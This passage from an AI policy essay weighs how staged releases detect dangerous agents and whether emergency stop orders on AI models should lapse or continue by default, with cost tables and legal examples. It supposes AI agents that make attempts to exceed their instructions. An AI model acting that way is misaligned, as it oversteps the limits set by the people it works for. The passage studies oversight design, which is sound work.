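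Anthropic's models came back in stages, and Perez notes that current laws almost entirely neglect staged returns. Suppose a dangerous AI agent would make an average of three detectable attempts to exceed its instructions in a week of work for 1,000 customers, and a safe one would make none. A dangerous agent would have about a 5% chance of making no attempts, so a week without any would lower the probability that the agent is dangerous from 34% to less than 3%. A limited release works well for testing agents that misbehave on their own. It is much less informative about misuse by criminals, who are rare enough that 1,000 customers may not include any, and it would be reckless if a single failure could start an epidemic.

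### Should a stop lapse or continue by default?

The worst outcome of a lapse rule is that a stop on a dangerous model expires. Suppose regulators impose 100 stops based on findings like the one above, and 34 of the models are dangerous while 66 are safe. A second, independent test is as accurate as the first but finishes before the deadline only 70% of the time. An alarm extends the stop, and a clean result ends it. If the test doesn't finish in time, the default determines whether the stop continues.

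| If there is no result by the deadline | Dangerous models back in use | Safe models still off |
|---|---|---|
| The stop lapses | 15 | 4 |
| The stop continues | 5 | 23 |

If each dangerous model in use costs $1 billion and each safe model kept out of use costs $300 million, letting stops lapse by default costs about $16 billion and letting them continue costs about $12 billion. Continuation would be the better default if the default had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

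But the default probably affects how hard the holder tries to get the test done. Suppose 95% of tests finish on time when the stop would otherwise lapse, but only 20% when it would otherwise continue. Lapsing by default then puts about 8 dangerous models back in use, leaves 5 safe ones off and costs $9.7 billion, while continuing by default puts 1 dangerous model back in use, leaves 54 safe ones off and costs $17.5 billion. The case for lapse depends on roughly this kind of difference in completion rates, which nobody has measured for AI. The Iran emergency at least shows how long a power can last when renewing it takes almost no effort.

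The answer also depends on how bad the danger is. In the second example, continuing the stop becomes cheaper than letting it lapse once a dangerous model in use costs more than about $2.2 billion, and a model that could help someone start a pandemic would cost far more. A sensible rule would let most stops lapse but, if the test is late, send cases of possible mass casualties to an independent body. That body could grant one extension of a fixed number of days without new evidence, after publishing the reason for the delay and the date it expects a result.

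EU law already lets restrictions continue by default in one case. If a national authority provisionally restricts an AI system that breaks the rules, the AI Act treats the measure as justified unless the Commission or another country's authority objects within three months. This applies even if no other authority has examined the system, though developers can still go to court.

Perez proposes that emergency orders should expire after a short period unless the authority argues afresh that they are necessary. He also discusses proposals for AI chips that would work only while someone periodically renewed their authorisation. These would shift the burden of proof to the developer, whose model would stop running unless the developer could justify continuing. That might suit the few most dangerous systems, but it would give whoever controlled the renewals an emergency power that never expired.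 A decision to refuse renewal would need outside evidence as much as any other order to stop a model.

Whichever default lawmakers choose, they have to prevent the holder of an emergency power from avoiding renewal by issuing a new order. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make new regulations when the old ones run out. An AI regulator with the same power could let a stop order expire on Friday and issue an identical one on Monday, citing the same finding. A second order on the same grounds should count as a renewal and need the same kind of outside evidence.
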